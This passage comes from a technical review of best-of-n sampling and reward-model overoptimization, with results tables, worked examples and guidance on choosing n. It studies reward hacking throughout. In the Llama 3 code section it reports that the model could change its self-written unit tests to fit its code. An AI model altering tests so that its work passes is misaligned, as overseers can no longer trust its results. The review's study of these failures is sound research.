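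They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and tested the rule on instruction following and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The proxies were rather weak, with rank correlations to the gold model of only 0.32 to 0.40 on the instructions. They used separate prompts as a development set, and then the similarity rule did better than plain best-of-n in a wide range of settings with up to 128 samples.

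Computing every answer's average similarity to the batch takes time proportional to n in these experiments, whereas similarity measures in general require comparing every pair of answers, which takes time that grows with n². The experiments avoid this because their embeddings are scaled to length one, so an answer's average similarity equals the dot product of its own embedding and the batch's average embedding.

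Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, return to the reference model's log-probability but give it an adjustable weight. They add it to a weighted sum of scores from any number of models and apply soft best-of-n to the total. They fit the weights on a small set of prompts with known true rewards, and a weight can be negative if a reward model scores bad answers above good ones.

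Their theory also shows why extra scorers may add little. In a simplified model of yes-or-no questions where each scorer alone is right 84% of the time, four independent scorers together are right 98% of the time. If the scorers' evidence has a correlation of 0.5, four together are right 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%. The ensembles of reward models in earlier experiments had this problem because their members had learned some of the same errors.

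### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the reference model. The network's prediction error is low for familiar answers and higher for unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward. Game-playing agents have long added the same kind of error to their reward to encourage them to explore new situations.

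Suppose the prediction error in the batch of eight is 4 for the long, wrong answer and 1 for each of the others. Subtracting this error lowers the long answer's score to 5 and a clear answer's to 6, so best-of-n selects a clear answer.

The researchers drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with the OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks also tested whether the penalty carries over to unfamiliar questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

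| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beats plain best-of-n by 3.3 points even when each method uses its best n. This is the clearest improvement over a well-chosen n in the experiments on these rules. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n, but the table shows that it falls 1.5 points after the peak.

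The penalty alone was better than the combination on the other two benchmarks, so much of the improvement came from ignoring a poor reward model. Format may also explain part of the improvement. In one example, the reward model gave a very high score to a wordy, incorrect answer that didn't present its result in the required form, while the penalty favored a short, correct answer that did. A reward model that already accounted for the required format might benefit less.

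The weight of the penalty, which ranges from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), matters but doesn't need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. When the predictor was trained to match a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at n = 512. A larger predictor matched the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it also learned to predict the features of unusual answers.

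### Soft selection for robot actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n as a way to choose a simulated robot arm's movements. At each decision, a policy that turns images and instructions into actions proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a second simulation predicted their outcomes and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers added known errors only to the second simulation, which let them compare its scores with accurate ones.

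They ran 60 task cases ten times each. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of the episodes safely and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. Best-of-75 with an accurate simulation improved these figures to 49.8% and 4.5%. The next table shows the results with the faulty simulations, at the λ that the researchers highlight for each error.

| Error in the simulation | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft selection |
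|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (λ = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (λ = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions (λ = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains in safe completion are one to four percentage points, and with 600 episodes each figure has a 90% margin of error of about three points. Picking the best of four λ values on the same episodes also makes soft selection look somewhat better than it is, for the same reason that best-of-n overstates the quality of its winner. Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest and report that no single λ was best for every error and both measures.

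They divided the scores by their typical spread before applying λ, so λ = 8 strongly favors the highest scores. A sequence that scores half a spread below the best one is only 2% as likely to be selected. The useful settings were therefore close to always picking the top-scoring sequence, and mostly randomized between sequences with nearly equal scores.

For one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the researchers also reported plain best-of-n at a smaller n. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion was 82% at n = 30 and 70% at n = 75. Soft selection at n = 75 reached 68%, so reducing n would have worked better. Refitting the relative weights of safety and progress, using a method based on Wang and colleagues' work, raised the figure to 86%. Across all the test cases, though, refitting barely changed safe completion for this error and made both measures worse when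 the arm responded too weakly.

No such rule can prevent every unsafe choice. In a test with noisy object positions, the researchers selected only from sequences that the simulation predicted to be safe. Unsafe decisions still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, because a larger batch contains more unsafe sequences that look safe and score well.

### Each rule at its best setting

In the four-answer example, we can compare the rules with each one tuned for the highest average true reward, a comparison most of these experiments don't include. The values for the soft, chi-squared and top-fraction rules assume an unlimited number of samples.

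| Rule | Parameter to tune | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | n | 4 | 5.90 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ | 0.4 | 5.26 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | 3.75 | 5.70 |
| Chi-squared rule | β | 0.7 | 6.00 |
| Top fraction | M | 3.3 | 6.83 |

Only the chi-squared and top-fraction rules beat best-of-4. The soft rule never excludes an answer, so even at its best setting it returns the short, wrong answer 10% of the time. It could match best-of-4 with n = 4 and a very large λ, but that would mean tuning n again. The chi-squared rule excludes both the short and the vague answers, but it raises the probability of the long, wrong answer by twice the factor it applies to the clear one. The top-fraction rule applies the same factor to both, which is ideal when the reward model separates good answers from bad ones but doesn't reliably rank the best.

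That ranking of the rules is specific to this example. If the answer with a proxy reward of 9 really were the best, plain best-of-n with a large n would almost always return it, while the top-fraction rule with M = 3.3 would return it only a sixth of the time.

The new parameters can also be set badly. With M = 10, the top-fraction rule's average true reward falls to 4.5, and with M = 20, the rule returns the long, wrong answer every time. Drawing more samples changes neither result. A developer therefore still needs some evidence about true reward to choose M, as they would to choose n.

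## How developers choose n in practice

A larger n takes more compute and can make users wait longer. Each extra sample also adds less proxy reward than the one before, and eventually more samples can lower true reward. The product and the quality of the reward model determine which of these limits matters first.

### Cost, delay and diminishing gains

Generation compute grows in proportion to n, while the gain from each added sample shrinks quickly. Without ties, one more sample raises the proxy win rate of best-of-n by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). This is 3.3 percentage points at n = 4, 0.33 at n = 16 and 0.02 at n = 64.

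Delay need not grow as fast, because a server can generate many answers at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why it usually still grows somewhat. The user has to wait for the longest of the n answers, which tends to be longer when n is larger. If the server is full, some answers have to wait for others to finish. Each additional answer also slows the others slightly.

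Overoptimization often appears only at a much larger n, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments with clean labels. But when the scores are poor, it can be the first limit, as it was in some of Khattar and colleagues' robot tasks. A developer choosing between 4 and 64 samples is mostly weighing quality against cost if the reward model is good, but if it is bad, quality may already be falling within that range.

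### Selecting answers for users: WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained language models to search the web and answer questions with references. They used an n of 4 for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can run a large model once or a smaller one several times. Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling was generally worthwhile, "but not too much". They chose three combinations of model size and n, and no other combination they tested gave better answers than these for the same computation.

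In the project's other measurements, doubling the size of the answering model raised its reward model score by about 0.09 points. At that rate, a model 64 times larger would score 0.54 points higher and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, win 63% of comparisons with the smaller one. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. By this rough comparison, sampling 64 times was about as useful as making the model 64 times larger, and it needed no further training.

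That 68% is also far below the proxy win rate. The reward model that selected the answers would have scored them higher than a single answer about 98.5% of the time, so most of the apparent advantage did not appear in human judgments.

Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well, with a preference rate of 58%, and combining it with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With many attempts, the model can visit more websites, and the reward model can then score the results. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the supervised model and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit. Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied, which gives best-of-n less variety to choose from.

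### Selecting training data: Llama 2 and Llama 3

Developers also train models on the answers that best-of-n selects, a method usually called rejection sampling. Users don't wait for this process, and each selected answer can improve many later ones, so the time and compute spent on sampling matter less. But training also carries selection errors into the model's weights.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open family of chat models, compares the highest reward among up to 100 samples with the median reward and treats the difference as the potential gain from training on the best answer. The difference keeps growing with n because the highest reward rises while the median stays the same. Since both numbers come from the reward model, the comparison can show diminishing returns but not overoptimization.

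The variety of the samples matters as well as their number. Developers can increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. For the version of Llama 2 already trained with reinforcement learning, the best of 10 to 100 samples scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep readjusting it.

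Meta repeated the process over several versions of the model. At first, each version learned only from samples of the version before it, and the third became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then also trained on the best samples from all earlier versions, and reports that this solved such problems. The rhyming failure shows that selection can damage an ability the reward model barely measures.

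*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt. It gives no reason for this range, but it describes a change in memory management that more than doubled the speed of sampling, which allows about twice as many samples in the same computing time.

By the log n formula, 10 to 30 samples correspond to 1.4 to 2.4 nats. But Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, and selection can accumulate across rounds, as it does in best-of-n distillation. Six perfect rounds of best-of-10 against a fixed reward model would be equivalent to best-of-1,000,000. In practice, the trained model copies the selected answers imperfectly, and Meta collected new human preferences in every round, which helps correct the reward model. Even so, the n used in a single round can greatly understate the total optimization.

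Meta also used other checks alongside the reward model. For non-English prompts, it checked that answers were in the right language before selecting among them. It removed data with too many emojis, exclamation points or apologies. To judge the quality of training examples, it combined reward model scores with ratings from Llama 3 itself. The two often disagreed, and together they identified more of the good examples than either did alone.

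According to Lambert, many details of rejection sampling, including how developers choose prompts and reward models, are poorly documented. The published values of n above are from 2021 to 2024, and computing costs and reward models have changed a lot since. A developer today would do better to measure the effect of n directly.

### Drawing the whole curve from one pool

Nakano and colleagues describe a way to measure best-of-n for every n up to N by reusing one pool of N answers. The more obvious way to measure best-of-64, for example, is to draw 64 answers, select one and judge it, but this wastes most of the answers, and the developer has to start again for every other value of n.

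Sort the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward and consider every possible set of n answers from it. The i-th answer wins a set if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The number of such sets is C(i − 1, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the total number of sets is C(N, n). The expected true reward of best-of-n is therefore estimated by a weighted average of the true rewards in the pool, in which the i-th answer has the weight

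C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

For N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The highest-ranked answer is the better one in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the lowest in none. The table applies the method to a pool containing one of each answer from the four-answer example.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
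| Short and wrong | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but vague | 5 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and clear | 7 | 8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 9 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated true reward** | | | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| **Actual true reward** | | | 4.35 | 5.37 | 5.78 | 5.90 |

For n = 2, the estimate is (1 × 5 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 1)/6 = 4.00. The estimates are correct on average over many pools, but this pool is unrepresentative, because the overrated answer makes up a quarter of it but only 5% of the reference model's answers. The error is largest at n = 4, where the estimate depends on a single answer.

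In a pool of N answers, the top answer gets a weight of n/N. With N = 1,000, that is 6.4% at n = 64 and 50% at n = 500. If each judgment has the same independent error, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 30 judgments at n = 64 and three at n = 500. Using more prompts reduces this noise, as does using a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest.

The developer doesn't have to judge every answer with equal care. In a pool of 1,000 answers, the top 100 carry about 99.9% of the weight at n = 64 but only about a third at n = 4, so measuring performance at small n requires judgments from across the pool.

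Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, in place of human judgments. Its scores predicted human preferences accurately up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to overestimate human preference at larger n, because answers that exploit the first reward model would eventually get inflated scores from the second as well. The ensemble experiments later showed the same kind of shared error.

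### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the calibration method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks directly for the peak of the curve. A developer collects answers with both proxy and true rewards and replaces each proxy reward with its percentile u. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the slope of the best-of-n curve is zero where

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it, so increasing n slightly moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the peak, the true reward gained above that percentile equals the true reward lost below it.

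HedgeTune approximates the integral with a sum over the labeled answers, solves for n numerically and rounds the result. In the earlier example with r(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the average true reward of best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5.

The calibration needs to happen only once for each reward model and type of prompt, but few of the labels fall among the high-scoring answers, where they matter most. Of M labeled answers, only about M/n score above the balancing point, which is about 16 of 1,000 at n = 64 and one of 1,000 at n = 1,000. To get more labels there, a developer could score many answers with the proxy and label a larger share of those near the top, as in the pool method, provided the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

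Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge when human labels are too expensive. In their larger experiment, a gold model had scored about 10 million answers. They acknowledge that developers often have only preference data, and in that case they recommend an ordinary search over settings.

The algorithm also assumes that the curve has one turning point, which isn't always true. With the same labels, the pool method shows the whole curve, including any second peak and the quality lost by choosing a smaller n.

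Both methods normally produce one n for all prompts. Suppose that when n increases from 4 to 64, true reward falls from 7 to 5 on half of a developer's prompts and rises from 5 to 8 on the other half. Best-of-64 has the higher average, 6.5 against 6.0, but gives worse responses to half of the prompts. Using the better n for each prompt would raise the average to 7.5.

### Different budgets for different prompts

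Several methods vary n by prompt, mainly to save computation. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) trains a predictor of how much reward each additional sample would add on a given prompt, and uses the predictions to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. The paper covers mathematics, programming and chat. If more samples are unlikely to help, the system can return a default response such as "I don't know" and use the samples on other prompts.

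*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) chooses n for each prompt without training a predictor. It first draws the same number of answers for every prompt in a batch and uses them to estimate each prompt's distribution of proxy rewards. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time to whichever prompt has the largest expected gain.

They give an example with 50 samples to divide between two prompts, one that the model solves 95% of the time and one that it solves 5% of the time. If each prompt gets 25 samples, the chance of solving the harder one is 72%. If each gets 10 and the remaining 30 go to a prompt that is still unsolved, the chance rises to 87%.

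The gains on real prompts were smaller. In the main experiment, Raman and colleagues used batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt, and used three-quarters of the samples in the first stage. They compared each batch's total proxy reward with the total from an equal split. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the median win rate was between 54% and 62%. Larger batches generally did better because they offered more chances to move samples between prompts.

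They also report that the method could compete with equal splits that had 20% more samples. To get this figure, they added up the method's chances of winning or tying against equal splits of 1 to 240 samples per prompt, and the median total was about 150. But this measure favors any method with a budget of 120. With a single prompt, ordinary best-of-120 would score more than 130, so the real saving is probably smaller than 20%.

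### Deciding when to stop

A developer handling one prompt at a time has no other prompts to take samples from, but can stop early after drawing a good answer. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of Pandora's box, a problem from economics. Each box costs c to open and contains a random reward, and the player keeps the best reward found. If all boxes have the same known distribution, the best strategy is to stop at the first reward v above a threshold t, where

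E[max(v − t, 0)] = c.

At this threshold, the expected gain from opening one more box exactly pays for it.

If reward is measured as the proxy percentile, the left side is (1 − t)²/2 and the threshold is 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.0002, the threshold is the 98th percentile, and reaching it takes 50 draws on average. Like any fixed threshold, this one needs about half as many draws as best-of-n for the same average percentile, here the 99th, but its KL divergence is slightly higher.

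In practice, the reward distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. The algorithm from Kalayci and colleagues estimates the threshold from the rewards so far, with a deliberate upward bias that makes it less likely to stop too soon. It matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations on average.

Drawing answers one at a time can be very slow. At five seconds each, 50 draws take more than four minutes, while a server with enough capacity could generate 99 answers at once in little more than the time for one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) compromises by drawing small batches and stopping once the best answer is good enough. One of its two modes uses a separate threshold for each total number of samples drawn so far. The threshold can then be higher for the best of 64 answers than for the best of eight, because the best of 64 is more likely to be overrated.

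Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches and use the measured delay of the first to decide on the second. If the best answer so far is at proxy percentile u, then m more answers are expected to improve it by

m/(m + 1) − u + uᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1).

At u = 0.90, ten more answers add 0.038 on average, but at u = 0.98 they add only 0.002. If a second batch must add more than 0.01 to justify the compute, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. If the server is busy and the extra delay raises that threshold to 0.05, it is better to stop in both cases.

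They tested the method in simulation on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and set of prompts. When delay was ignored, it matched the proxy reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. It would have saved 25.0% with the exact reward distributions, and drawing answers one at a time could have saved up to 48.75%. The next table shows the saving in total cost when one second of delay counts as much as 100 generations.

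| How delay depends on batch size | Saving without using measured delay | Saving with measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half of the delay grows with batch size | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Delay is proportional to batch size | 9.9% | 28.2% |

These figures assume that delays vary widely and that the first batch's delay predicts the second's very well. The saving is small unless larger batches are much slower. Jacobson and colleagues describe two other stopping rules from 2026. BEACON updates an estimate of each prompt's rewards as samples arrive. LAND learns from calibration prompts and sets its stopping cost to meet a target average number of samples.

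The savings reported for AdaBoN, the Pandora's box method and the two-batch method are all measured in proxy reward, so they don't show whether the answers were as good. A stopping threshold is also an optimization budget, as the four-answer example shows. Stopping at the first answer that scores at least 7 takes 3.3 draws on average and does as well as the top-fraction rule at its best setting. Stopping only at a score of 9 takes 20 draws on average and always returns the overrated answer.

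Adaptive budgets can also give the most samples to the wrong prompts. They favor prompts with a wide spread of scores, where another sample might score much higher, but the spread may come from errors in the reward model rather than real differences in quality.

### Imperfect checkers for code and mathematics

Programs and mathematical answers seem to allow a larger n, because a developer can run tests or compare a result with a known answer. But tests can miss mistakes. Suppose the reference model is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a share f of incorrect ones. If best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers, then as n grows, its chance of being correct approaches

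p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Chance that one answer is correct | Limit with f = 1% | Limit with f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% |

The same checker can be excellent on easy problems and poor on hard ones, because hard problems produce many more incorrect answers that it might accept. If 1% of samples are correct and the checker accepts 5% of incorrect ones, best-of-16 is correct 10.5% of the time and best-of-64 is correct 16.5% of the time, with almost no improvement beyond that. With a perfect checker, best-of-64 would be correct 47% of the time, and accuracy would keep improving with more samples. At n = 64, improving the tests therefore helps more than drawing more samples.

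Accuracy levels off here as n grows instead of falling, as with any pass-or-fail score when ties are broken at random. If developers then use a reward model to choose among the accepted answers, overoptimization becomes possible again, as in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments with the OpenAssistant reward model.

For math problems, a developer can also count how often the model reaches each answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that combine these counts with reward scores. Combining them protects against choosing a rare answer with an inflated score, but fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

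Checkers are especially useful for producing training data. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that scores each answer as right or wrong and keeps all the right ones, instead of only the top-scoring one. With this method, a larger n doesn't change which kinds of answer the developer keeps for a given prompt, but it produces more of them and adds answers to harder prompts. If the model solves a prompt half the time, 16 samples will almost always include a correct answer, but if it solves the prompt 1% of the time, they have only a 15% chance of including one.

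Meta's experience with code for Llama 3 illustrates both kinds of checker error. Meta generated about one million programming dialogues and tested the solutions with automatic code analysis and with unit tests that the model wrote itself. The model could revise solutions that failed, and about 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. The model could also change the tests to fit its code, so passing them did not prove that a solution was correct.

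For other code data, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a strict filter in which earlier versions of Llama 3 graded both correctness and style. Keeping only answers with perfect grades initially lowered benchmark performance, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Drawing more samples for those prompts could also have kept them, but would have taken more compute.

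### A worked choice of n

Suppose a developer draws a pool of several hundred answers to each of 500 typical prompts, has reliable judges rate them on a ten-point scale, and uses the pool method to estimate true reward. Generating and scoring each answer costs $0.002, and the developer values one additional point of quality at $0.05 per request. The figures are invented for illustration.

| n | Cost per request | Average delay | Average true reward | Value of quality minus cost |
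|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.002 | 4.0 s | 5.00 | $0.248 |
| 2 | $0.004 | 4.3 s | 5.45 | $0.269 |
| 4 | $0.008 | 4.7 s | 5.80 | $0.282 |
| 8 | $0.016 | 5.2 s | 6.10 | $0.289 |
| 16 | $0.032 | 5.8 s | 6.30 | $0.283 |
| 32 | $0.064 | 6.9 s | 6.40 | $0.256 |
| 64 | $0.128 | 9.0 s | 6.35 | $0.190 |

The best choice is n = 8, although true reward is highest at n = 32. Going from 8 to 16 samples costs 1.6 cents and adds 0.20 points, which are worth only one cent. If the average delay had to stay below five seconds, the developer would choose n = 4 and give up 0.30 points.

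A developer generating training data would choose a different n from the same table. Delay doesn't matter in this case, and a better answer might be worth $1 per point because the model learns from it. Going from 16 to 32 samples then adds 10 cents of value for 3.2 cents, so the developer would choose n = 32. At 64 samples, the measured reward is 0.05 points lower than at 32. If that difference has a standard error of 0.05, the drop could be noise, but there is still no reason to pay twice as much.
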